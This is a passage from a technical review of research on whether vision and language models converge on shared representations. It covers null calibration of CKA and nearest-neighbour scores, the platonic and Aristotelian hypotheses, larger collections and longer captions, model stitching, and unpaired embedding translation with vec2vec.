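When d is much smaller than n, the chance level is about d/n, the rate Gröger and colleagues derive. With 1,024 items, the full formula gives about 0.16 for a width of 192 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192, about the range of widths that the layers in the experiment covered. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level, so researchers have to estimate it separately for each pair of networks.

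Width also exaggerates real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations share part of their signal, their measured CKA approaches 1 as they get wider and the number of items stays the same, even if their true CKA is, for example, 0.25.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem. Its chance level, about 0.01 here, is k/(n − 1) whatever the width of the layers.

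Depth can inflate similarity scores because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and the best of many scores is more likely to be high by chance. Similarly, one die averages 3.5, but the highest of ten dice averages 5.8. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 layer pairs, while two models with 12 layers each have only 144. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess of the best score over the average is at most proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs. This bound grows slowly, but the excess adds to the effect of width, and deeper models also tend to be wider.

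### Null calibration step by step

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how similar the same two networks look when their inputs no longer correspond. For a vision model and a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one. Use the same shuffled order for every layer of the language model.
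3. Compute all the layer pairs again and keep the highest. Repeat this with, say, 500 different shuffles.
4. Sort the real score and the 500 shuffled ones from lowest to highest. The 476th of these 501 scores is the threshold τ, and at most 5 per cent of the scores lie above it.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity remains 1:

calibrated score = (real score − τ) / (1 − τ)

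Negative calibrated scores are set to zero. Shuffling preserves each network's geometry, so width inflates the shuffled scores as much as the real one. Depth does too, because each shuffled score is also the highest from the same number of layer pairs. In tests on noise, correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score still left it too high.

Suppose the best CKA between a vision model and a large language model is 0.55 and the threshold is 0.48. The calibrated score is (0.55 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 0.07/0.52, or about 0.13. The table compares this case with three others. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

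| Invented case | Real score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, small language model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| CKA, large language model | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours, small language model | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Nearest neighbours, large language model | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.15 |

CKA nearly doubles from the small model to the large one, but this increase disappears after calibration because the threshold also rises. Calibration hardly changes the neighbour score because its threshold is close to zero for both models.

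The method works for any similarity measure, and for CKA it closely matches a correction that other researchers had derived mathematically. But it tests only whether the two networks have anything in common, so the two models that agree on sixteen topics and nothing else would pass easily. The method also assumes that all items are interchangeable. If the collection contained several pictures of the same church, for example, one would have to restrict the shuffling to preserve that group.

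### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of models, each combining one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 items from Wikipedia. For each measure, they then correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
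| CKA (unbiased) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of the kernel. Procrustes measures how closely one set of vectors fits another after the best possible rotation. Procrustes takes much longer to calibrate, so its figures cover only 48 pairs.

The neighbour score keeps nearly all of its trend after correction. Gröger and colleagues write that the trend in CKA disappears, which is fair for the unbiased version but too strong for the linear one, where a correlation of 0.45 remains. Their table leaves out RSA, which would have been useful to include because it compares distances across the whole set of items, and its chance level stayed near zero at every width in their tests on noise.

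After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, and for most pairs, none of the 500 shuffled scores was as high as the real one. But CKA no longer supports the claim that similarity across the whole set of items rises steadily with capability. Huh and colleagues based their case on nearest neighbours, so the correction has little effect on their main evidence. It is a bigger problem for studies that rely on CKA to show convergence.

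The results for video were similar. Gröger and colleagues compared the language models with VideoMAE, a family of video models, on 1,024 videos and their captions. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. The neighbour score rose clearly with language-model capability, but only for the two largest video models. This suggests that a weak video model limits the similarity, no matter how good the language model is.

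These results led Gröger and colleagues to propose the Aristotelian hypothesis, which limits convergence to local neighbourhoods. They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, because his *Categories* discusses how things relate to one another. They say it "refines rather than refutes" the platonic hypothesis. If two networks had exactly the same geometry, every item would have the same neighbours in both, so the platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. The reverse isn't true, because networks with the same neighbours can still arrange distant items differently.

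This implication is only guaranteed for an exact match. Two networks might place the same sixteen topics far apart and in the same arrangement, but arrange the items within each topic in unrelated ways. Their CKA would be close to 1, while their neighbour score would be only 0.16. Real networks match imperfectly, so a study needs to measure both agreement across the whole set and agreement among neighbours, which are partly separate.

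Gröger and colleagues also conclude that networks agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They base this on a version of CKA in which only very close items count as similar. Its raw value was near 1, as it would be for almost any two wide representations, and after calibration it was about zero. This is weak evidence, because a measure that treats nearly all pairs of items as unrelated is unlikely to detect agreement about distances. When they used a broader definition of "close", the similarity was above chance, although it did not rise steadily with capability.

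### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

In September 2026, You and colleagues challenged the Aristotelian interpretation. They argue that the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, and that either property could explain why its trend survives while CKA's fades.

They therefore distinguish relational structure (which items are related to each other) from metric geometry (the numerical distances or similarities between items). They measure both, locally and across the whole set.

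| | Relational structure | Metric geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours | Shared nearest neighbours, with less credit when distances differ |
| Whole set | Shared links in a spanning tree | Shared links in a spanning tree, with less credit when distances differ |

The minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. To build it, one goes through all pairs of items from the closest to the furthest apart and links each pair that is not already connected through earlier links. A tree of n items always has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths.

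In the earlier example with the horse and the wagon, network A's tree has the links dog–cat, horse–dog, horse–wagon and cat–trout. Network B's tree has dog–cat, horse–cat, horse–wagon and dog–trout. Two of the four links match, so the score is 0.5. Moving the wagon ten times further out in network B, which sharply lowered CKA, leaves the links and the score unchanged.

You et al. used the same 1,024 items, nearly the same models and the same calibration method. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both neighbours and trees, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores ranked the pairs in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that networks converge on relational structure across the whole set of items as well as in local neighbourhoods.

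However, the correlation may be high simply because the tree is also largely a local measure. The tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. At most two items can share such a link, so a set of n items has at least n/2 of them, which is more than half of the tree's n − 1 links. In the example with the horse and the wagon, these links make up the entire tree in both networks. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links need not be long and that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. A stricter test would count only links between items that are not among each other's ten nearest neighbours. This would show whether the networks also agree on how separate groups of items connect.

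To add distances, You and colleagues first rescale each network's distances to a common scale. Each shared neighbour or link then receives a weight:

weight = exp(−|ln(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ)

Here τ sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates and is unrelated to the threshold in null calibration. If a distance is 10 per cent longer in one network than in the other, the link gets a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and practically zero at τ = 0.01.

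The average neighbour score fell to 86 per cent of its value when distance is ignored at τ = 1, 39 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 6 per cent at τ = 0.01. The tree score fell almost identically, to 83, 35 and 5 per cent. These figures are roughly what one would see if the distances for shared neighbours differed by 15 to 20 per cent on average, many by less. Whether this counts as poor agreement depends on how much neighbour distances vary. If all items had their nearest neighbours at about the same distance, two networks could match this well by chance. Calibration wouldn't reveal this, because networks with shuffled captions share hardly any neighbours whose distances one could compare.

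Because a stricter requirement can only lower the scores, You and colleagues also tested whether larger models still scored higher than smaller ones. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and calibrated score within each model family.

| Models that vary in size | Distances ignored | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, scored on neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
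| Language, scored on trees | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision, scored on neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision, scored on trees | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

The correlation weakens in all four rows, and the drop from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 is statistically significant in each. The strictest settings are hard to interpret because they count only links with almost identical distances. The score then depends on a few links, and the extra noise would weaken any correlation with size.

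The results at τ = 0.1 are more informative. For language models, the correlation is only about half as strong as when distances are ignored. For vision models, it is still above 0.7, so larger vision models still agree more with language models than smaller ones do, even when distances have to match fairly well. The evidence that convergence weakens once distances matter is therefore stronger for growing language models than for growing vision models.

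You et al. found the same overall weakening when they replaced distances with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and when they used a definition of distance that adapts to how the items spread locally. They also found it in 143 pairs of visual and language models compared on videos and captions.

The two reanalyses agree, but they are less independent than they may seem, since both use the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues for their main results, with language models from the same three families. They are good evidence about how to interpret that one experiment. Whether the similarity holds with larger collections and more detailed captions is a separate question.

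## How fine-grained the agreement between vision and language models is

A collection of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures contains few cars. For a photograph of a red hatchback, the vision model's nearest picture may therefore be a lorry, and the language model's nearest caption may be the lorry's caption. The two models then share a neighbour, but they agree on nothing finer than "road vehicle". A collection of 15 million has plenty of cars, so the vision model can pick one photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make. The models then no longer share a neighbour, although both choices are sensible.

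The mutual nearest-neighbour score therefore becomes a finer test as the collection grows, if k stays the same. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 items, but the closest 0.00007 per cent of 15 million.

### Larger collections

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, one of a million Wikipedia items and one of 15 million captioned pictures from the wider web. They first removed repeated captions and near-identical pictures. For DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA model, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per query to about one for every twelve queries. This is still more than the one for every 150,000 queries expected by chance. But most of the remaining matches in the large collections were near-duplicates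 that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped by a few pixels.

Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models from the same modality, to check whether any two models would diverge in such a crowded space, where tiny differences can reorder the candidates. Scores for the two pairs from a single family, two sizes of OpenLLaMA and two sizes of DINOv2, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, which were trained differently, agreed less than the same-family pairs, but their score was also fairly stable. No same-modality pair lost more than about half its score, whereas the score between language and vision at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold.

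When k is always n/100, the score between language and vision stays stable as the collection grows. This can happen even if two models agree only on sixteen topics, as in the earlier example. Each topic contains n/16 items, so the expected score is (n/100)/(n/16) = 0.16 for a collection of any size. With 15 million items, two models can share many of their 150,000 nearest neighbours without agreeing on any fine distinction.

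The link with capability depends on k in the same way. Among a million items, stronger language models were no more similar to DINOv2 than weaker ones at k = 10, but the trend returned at k = n/100. The Aristotelian hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues is therefore about "local neighbourhoods" only in a loose sense, because the agreement that survived null calibration was measured over the closest 1 per cent of a small collection.

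The drop also appeared with larger models, other families of language models, and CLIP as the vision model. Choosing the best layers again at each size did not prevent it. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern for video and sound, in collections of up to 100,000 items.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports the same conclusion without changing the size of the collection. It groups items into clusters and compares equal numbers of points at each level. The similarity between DINOv2 and two language models was substantially stronger across cluster centres than among items within a cluster.

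### Longer captions and the same-modality ceiling

A language model can't match pictures by camera angle if the captions never mention it. The drop in scores might therefore reflect missing information rather than a different way of organising the same information. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini, a Google model that can describe pictures, write new captions of about 480 words for the million Wikipedia pictures. With these captions, the scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew.

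They then used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, with Gemini captions ranging from a single sentence to more than 1,000 words. Their ceiling was the similarity between two good vision models given the same pictures. The table shows the similarity between language and vision as a share of that ceiling.

| Measure | Share of the vision–vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
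| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each class | 77–85% |

Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Language models given the same captions agreed closely with one another at every length.

CKA comes much closer to the ceiling than RSA because it relies on a few large directions. When Koepke and colleagues reduced both representations to their three largest directions, RSA between language and vision was 0.75. Restoring the smaller directions lowered RSA to 0.55 but CKA by only 0.01. The smaller directions are not just noise, since including them hardly reduced agreement between two vision models or between two language models.

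Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and vision models share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. The RSA figures don't entirely fit this conclusion. Similarity within a class comes closer to its ceiling than similarity across all images does, whereas it should be furthest from its ceiling if agreement simply faded from coarse to fine. Similarity between class averages is also fairly high, at 0.79 compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how individual pictures in different classes relate, such as whether a particular teapot is closer to a particular zebra or to a particular lorry. Huh and colleagues rejected CKA partly because they doubted that agreement on such comparisons matters.

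The ceiling is also hard to reach because two vision models receive exactly the same pixels, while a language model receives only Gemini's description of the image. A caption of 1,000 words may still omit much of what a vision model uses, and averaging the vectors of all its fragments into one may blur the details it does contain. The plateau is good evidence that making captions longer in this way won't close the gap, but it doesn't show that the models would organise identical information differently.

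### Several captions for one picture

Real collections often lack the one-to-one pairing of pictures and captions that the derivation of a common kernel requires. In the Wikipedia data, 2,716 pictures share the caption "coat of arms", and about a quarter of the pictures have more than one caption.

Koepke and colleagues relaxed the one-to-one pairing, using a dataset with twelve generated images for each text prompt and eleven generated captions for each photograph. The neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per photograph.

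Most of this results from how the score works. When an image has eleven other images from the same prompt, they can fill all ten of its neighbour places. The language model has only one vector for that prompt, so its ten neighbours must be other prompts. The score would then be zero even if the models agreed perfectly about which prompts are related. RSA and CKA, computed on the same data, hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the result as a limitation of the neighbour score. It is not evidence that the representations diverge when a picture has several captions.

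Averaging several captions of the same photograph, by contrast, increases the agreement between vision and language models. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used linear prediction from a vision model's representations to a language model's, scored on items left out of the fit. They used 1,000 photographs with five human captions each, plus paraphrases. The predictions improved as they averaged more captions per photograph, up to about ten. Averaging several generated images per caption also helped. Neither kind of averaging helped when they shuffled the image-caption pairs, so averaging does not automatically raise the score.

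He and colleagues also compared pairs of images generated from the same prompt and found that the images people preferred matched the prompt's representation better than the rejected ones did. They take this as evidence of fine-grained agreement. The result does show that the match depends on more than the general topic, but the preferred image may just contain more of what the prompt describes. Finding that one group of images fits its prompts better is also much easier than picking the same ten neighbours out of millions. The benefit from averaging is consistent with coarse agreement, because an average keeps what the captions have in common and loses the details that differ.

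### Does similarity still rise with capability?

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would become more similar to vision models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues used 19 older language models to fit straight lines that predicted a model's similarity to the vision model DINOv2 from its test result. They then applied the lines to 36 newer models. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² for the newer models was between −0.58 and −1.75. A negative value means the old line predicts worse than guessing the newer models' average similarity. Similarity seemed to level off, including for newer models without the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant.

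The lines did better on predicting Wikipedia text (R² = 0.49) and choosing a sensible continuation of a passage (R² = 0.30), two tests closer to what language models learn in training. With calibrated RSA or CKA in place of the neighbour score, the lines failed on all six tests.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend does continue if the captions are good enough. They measured how similar 21 language models were to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and correlated that similarity with the language models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions, 0.26 (not significant) with short machine-written captions, and 0.66 with DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI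 descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference.

The correlation on DOCCI was 0.73 for ARC, a test of school science. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed no significant correlation. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC depend on facts about the world that pictures also reflect, while mathematical reasoning depends less on such facts.

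| | Koepke and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 19 older, 36 newer | 21, older and newer together |
| Vision models | Four sizes of DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
| Captions | Original Wikipedia captions | Wikipedia, machine-written and DOCCI |
| Neighbours | 10 of 1,024 | 10 of 1,024 |
| Test | Does the older models' line predict the newer ones? | Do similarity and test results rise together? |
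| Result for MMLU | R² = −0.66 | r = 0.46 (Wikipedia), 0.66 (DOCCI) |

These results are compatible because similarity could rise with capability and then level off. The correlation across all models would then be positive, but a line fitted to the early part of the trend would overshoot the later models. The set of 21 models includes BLOOMZ, an early and fairly weak family, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between old and new models. A correlation among only the recent models would better test whether the trend continues.

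Caption quality is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is not yet strong. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.85, a range that includes the Wikipedia result. DOCCI also has different pictures, so the captions may not be the only cause. Repeating the comparison on the same Wikipedia pictures with better captions would separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures.

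Both studies use the closest 1 per cent of a small collection here, so their dispute is about coarse similarity. Herbst and colleagues varied the size of the collection, but only downwards from 1,024, and they changed k in proportion. The two studies are consistent with the idea that language models with more factual knowledge agree better with vision models about broad content, perhaps with diminishing returns, but they provide no evidence that fine-grained agreement rises with capability. The comparison requires access to a model's internal activity, so both studies cover only openly available language models, none of which is among the strongest systems of 2026.

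### What counts as a high score

Herbst and colleagues compared the neighbour scores of several kinds of model pair. Networks with random weights provide a floor, and pairs of models of the same modality, which score around 0.5, provide a practical ceiling. Separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with short human captions. This is about twice the best score that Huh and colleagues found with Wikipedia captions.

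Models trained jointly on pictures and text are a further comparison:

| Jointly trained model | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

The best separately trained pairs beat CLIP and SigLIP 2 on COCO and DOCCI, though not the much larger Qwen model. This can happen because CLIP is trained to place a picture close to its own caption, which does not require the two to have the same ten nearest neighbours. The separately trained pairs also used a large language model built for comparing texts, while CLIP and SigLIP 2 accept only short passages and had to process long captions in pieces.

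A small share of each representation's dimensions accounts for most of the agreement between vision and language models. Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which a representation varies most. The language models' vectors had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, and about 100 were enough to preserve most of the neighbour score. Much stronger compression destroyed it. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, the first ten dimensions captured most of the similarity, and in the ImageNet experiment RSA peaked at three dimensions. These studies use different models, data and measures, so the exact number means little.

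### Can a linear map ever join the two?

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that today's weak match between vision and language models won't become a strong one as the models get larger, because pictures and text contain different information.

Their argument starts from a theorem about concepts. Let vᵢ be the vector for concept i in one model, such as the average over many pictures of zebras, and wᵢ the vector for the same concept in the other. A linear map that turns every vᵢ into wᵢ exists if and only if, for all choices of weights aᵢ,

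Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

Linear maps preserve weighted sums. If zebra = horse + stripes in the first model, a linear map that sends "horse" and "stripes" to their counterparts in the second model must send "zebra" to the sum of those counterparts. If the second model's "zebra" is somewhere else, no linear map can match all three concepts. If the two models have identical inner products between all their concepts, a linear map can match the concepts and also preserve distances.

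Gideoni and colleagues argue that vision and language models fail both conditions. They compared the cosine similarity of pairs of pictures from the COCO dataset with that of their captions. For two photographs of small birds on branches, the similarity was 0.97 between the captions but −0.06 between the images. The two values differed by more than 0.4 for about 2 per cent of pairs. The typical difference between a vision model and a language model was 3.3 times that between two closely related language models.

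They also collected pictures for 746 concepts from a standard set of word analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". A model passes this example if "woman" is among the ten concepts nearest to the vector queen − king + man. Every language model passed more than 75 per cent of the time, and every vision model less than 45 per cent. Many of the concepts are countries, cities or abstract words such as "unreasonable", which are hard to show in pictures.

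These tests establish less than Gideoni and colleagues claim. On their measure of cosine similarities, DINOv3 differs from CLIP's vision model by a ratio of 10.9, far more than it differs from a language model, so the measure evidently reflects much more than the difference between pictures and text. In the analogy test, a relation that holds in language but not in vision rules out a map from language to vision, but a map from vision to language may still exist. The theorem also requires exact relations, and real analogies are approximate. In a layer of 768 neurons, 746 concept vectors will usually have no exact relations, and the theorem then guarantees a linear map.

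Such a map might just be a lookup table that works only for the concepts used to build it. Testing a map on new concepts is therefore more informative, and Gideoni and colleagues did this too. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, consist of a vision model and a language model joined by an adapter, a small component that converts one model's vectors into input for the other. If the two representations had the same structure, an adapter trained on horses and giraffes should also work for zebras, as long as both models already represent zebras.

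Gideoni and colleagues trained adapters on captioned pictures after removing a few concepts from the data, including zebra, pizza and umbrella. A small captioning system named the missing concept in 1.2 per cent of pictures, compared with 84.0 per cent after training on all the data. More complex, nonlinear adapters reached at most 2.2 per cent. In LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 21.5 and 87.3 per cent.

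This is a clear failure, as the argument predicted, but LLaVA did better, which leaves open whether scale helps. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that some examples slipped through their filter. In an early run they had removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and about twenty leftover examples were enough to make the model recognise toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter roughly halved how often the model recognised the missing concepts. The failure could also have other causes, since a system that never sees the word "zebra" in its training captions may simply learn not to use it. Repeating the experiment with two vision models, or two language models, would show how much of the failure is specific to crossing from pictures to text.

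Gideoni and colleagues also built 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision models. Versions whose vision model was more similar to the language model tended to do better on four tests of known weaknesses, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The correlation was much smaller on two tests of visual reasoning. This makes it less likely that the correlation on the first four tests arose because some vision models were better at everything, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that raising similarity would fix the weaknesses.

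Their conclusion that the mismatch will persist at any scale assumes that the data cause it, which is hard to dispute for details that captions leave out. They accept that partial similarity probably exists and argue only against the claim that the representations become equivalent, so how far the representations can converge remains open. Their theorems concern exact maps, so an approximate match, like the agreement "approximately up to a rotation" in the subtitle of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), would not contradict them.

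The training method may matter as well as the data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) examines networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. It proves that two such networks reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. In its experiments, a text network trained this way, with 109 million parameters, was more similar to vision models than were language models 660 times its size trained on over 100 times as much text. If other groups can reproduce this, part of the present gap between vision and language models comes from training language models to predict the next piece of text, and a different objective could narrow it without larger models.

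## Tests that swap or translate representations between networks

Researchers can compare representations more directly than with a similarity score by feeding one network's representation into another network and checking whether the second can still do its task. If it can, the representation contains the information the second network needs, in a form it can use after a simple conversion. The result can also depend on which network supplies the representation, which a symmetric score such as CKA can't show.

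### Stitching two networks together

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced this test, called model stitching, in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of scenes were compatible with AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the idea into a general method:

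1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the sender's early layers and the receiver's later layers.
3. Insert a small trainable layer, usually a linear one, between them.
4. Train only this layer, using the training examples for the receiver's task.
5. Measure the result on new examples:

stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the receiver

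The extra layer is needed because even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail if joined directly. It has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. To check that it was simple enough, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the linear layer could not make up for a useless representation.

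The stitching penalty was at most 3 percentage points for networks trained on small photographs from different random starts. It was at most 5 points when one network had learned from labelled pictures and the other from unlabelled ones, although CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. The two measures disagree partly because CKA counts all variation, useful or not. Adding a thousand neurons with random activity to a layer lowers its CKA with other networks, but a stitch can give those neurons a weight of zero.

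Early layers from networks that were wider, or had trained for longer or on more data, also improved weaker networks that received them. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, a label Huh and colleagues later borrowed.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from the similarity of the two networks' kernels. Similar kernels are therefore a reason to expect stitching to work well, but it can also work well without them, as the thousand random neurons illustrate.

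### Successful stitches between networks that use different cues

Stitching can succeed where one would expect it to fail. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected late layers of one small image network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch had found a representation that differed from the one the receiving network normally gets but happened to produce the right outputs.

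In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one set of pictures, each digit always had its own background colour, so a network could classify them by shape or by colour. They trained a receiver network on pictures with random colours, which forced it to use shape, and a sender network that could use only colour. After stitching, the combined network classified the first set more accurately than the receiver did alone.

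Some information about shape might have passed through the sender, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares, with a receiver trained only on grey digits. The stitched network scored 100 per cent at every layer they tried, while the receiver scored 99 per cent on its own digits. The stitch also worked when they replaced the sender with random noise grouped into ten clusters, one for each class.

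This is possible because the sender's activity already falls into ten separate clusters. If the cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including points that the receiver classifies as ten different digits. Smith and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around each centre.

The experiments with coloured squares and noise depart from normal practice, because the stitch learns a task that the receiver was never trained on. But the first experiment has the usual design, in which both networks can do the task, and it still fails to distinguish colour from shape. A successful stitch therefore shows that the sender separates the right categories, but not which properties of the input it uses.

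Stitches at early layers may be better evidence of similarity, since early layers usually separate the categories less well. When Smith and colleagues fed clustered noise into a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5 per cent if the noise entered at either of the two earliest points and at least 96 per cent if it entered later, compared with 76 per cent for the intact network on real pictures. They caution that the early stitches might also have worked with longer training.

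They also stitched a network to itself and found that its accuracy rose. The stitch therefore does some processing, which weakens the argument that a sender must have a better representation if it improves the receiver's accuracy.

One remedy is to fit the stitch to the receiver's normal activity instead of the correct answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares these two approaches, which it calls direct matching and task loss matching. For a linear stitch, direct matching is an ordinary regression, as Klabunde and colleagues note. Direct matching should expose the colour network if the test pictures combine digits and colours at random, because colour then carries no information about the receiver's response to shape. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to ordinary stitching ignoring the networks'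 invariances, and proposes a form of stitching that takes them into account. Invariances are changes to an input that leave a network's response the same, such as a change of digit for a colour network or a change of background for a shape network.

### Describing an item by its distance from landmarks

In 2022 Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to make representations interchangeable without training a stitch, called relative representations. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares it to giving a location by its distance from known landmarks. The procedure is:

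1. Choose k items, called anchors, and run them through both networks.
2. For any other item z, compute the cosine similarity between its vector and each anchor's vector, separately in each network.
3. Use this list of k similarities in place of the original vector:

r(z) = [cos(f(z), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(z), f(aₖ))]

Suppose network A represents "dog" as (1, 0), "car" as (0, 1) and "wolf" as (0.8, 0.6). Network B has the same layout turned by 90 degrees, with "dog" at (0, 1), "car" at (−1, 0) and "wolf" at (−0.6, 0.8). If "wolf" is instead described by its cosine similarity to two anchors, "dog" and "car", it becomes (0.8, 0.6) in both networks.

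The new vector contains the input's cosine similarities to the anchors, which form part of one row of the kernel. The method therefore depends on the two networks having similar kernels. It fails if one network's representation is stretched by different amounts in different directions, even though a linear stitch could undo the stretching. It also requires some paired data, because both networks have to process the same anchors.

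### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Search engines and other programs often store a text as a single vector, called an embedding, so that they can quickly find texts with similar meanings. Embeddings from different models are normally incompatible, but if two models have embedded the same texts, one can use regression to fit a translation between them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that one model's embeddings can be translated into another's even when the two sets come from entirely different texts and nobody can run the first model.

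The strong platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks with the same objective and modality converge on a common representation, and that one can learn to translate between their representations without matched examples. It is stronger than the original hypothesis because the translation must be learnable from the shape of each network's cloud of embeddings alone, but narrower because it covers only networks that share an objective and modality.

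Their system, vec2vec, has an input adapter for each model, a shared network in the middle and an output adapter for each model. To translate from model 1 to model 2, it uses the first model's input adapter, the shared network and the second model's output adapter. Call this translation F₁ and the reverse one F₂. Training combines four objectives:

| Objective | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Translated vectors that another network can tell from real ones |
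| Reconstruction | Changes to a vector after it passes through the shared network and back to its own space |
| Cycle consistency | Changes after a vector is translated to the other space and back, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² |
| Vector space preservation | Translated vectors whose inner products with one another do not fit the target space |

The adversarial objective applies both to the translated vectors and to the common representation in the middle, but it isn't enough by itself. If texts about cooking and football formed clusters of the same size and shape, a translation could swap the two topics and still produce a realistic distribution of vectors. The inner products help prevent this, because cooking and football will usually have different relations to other topics.

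Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short passages, then tested it on 65,536 others in batches of 8,192. For each translated vector, they checked whether the nearest real vector in the target space belonged to the same text, which would happen by chance one time in 8,192.

The vec2vec tests used five text models, giving 20 directions of translation. Six of these directions connect models built on the same pretrained network, BERT, and provide little evidence, because the untranslated vectors already picked out the right text at least 99 per cent of the time. In the other 14, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while vectors translated by vec2vec picked out the right text 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

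Cosine similarity between translated vectors and their targets was 0.74 to 0.92, but a high score does not guarantee a correct match. For one pair of models, GTR and E5, vec2vec and a standard method for matching two clouds of points both reached 0.83, yet vec2vec found the right text 84 per cent of the time and the standard method almost never did. When all the vectors in a space point in roughly similar directions, even a wrong match has a high cosine similarity.

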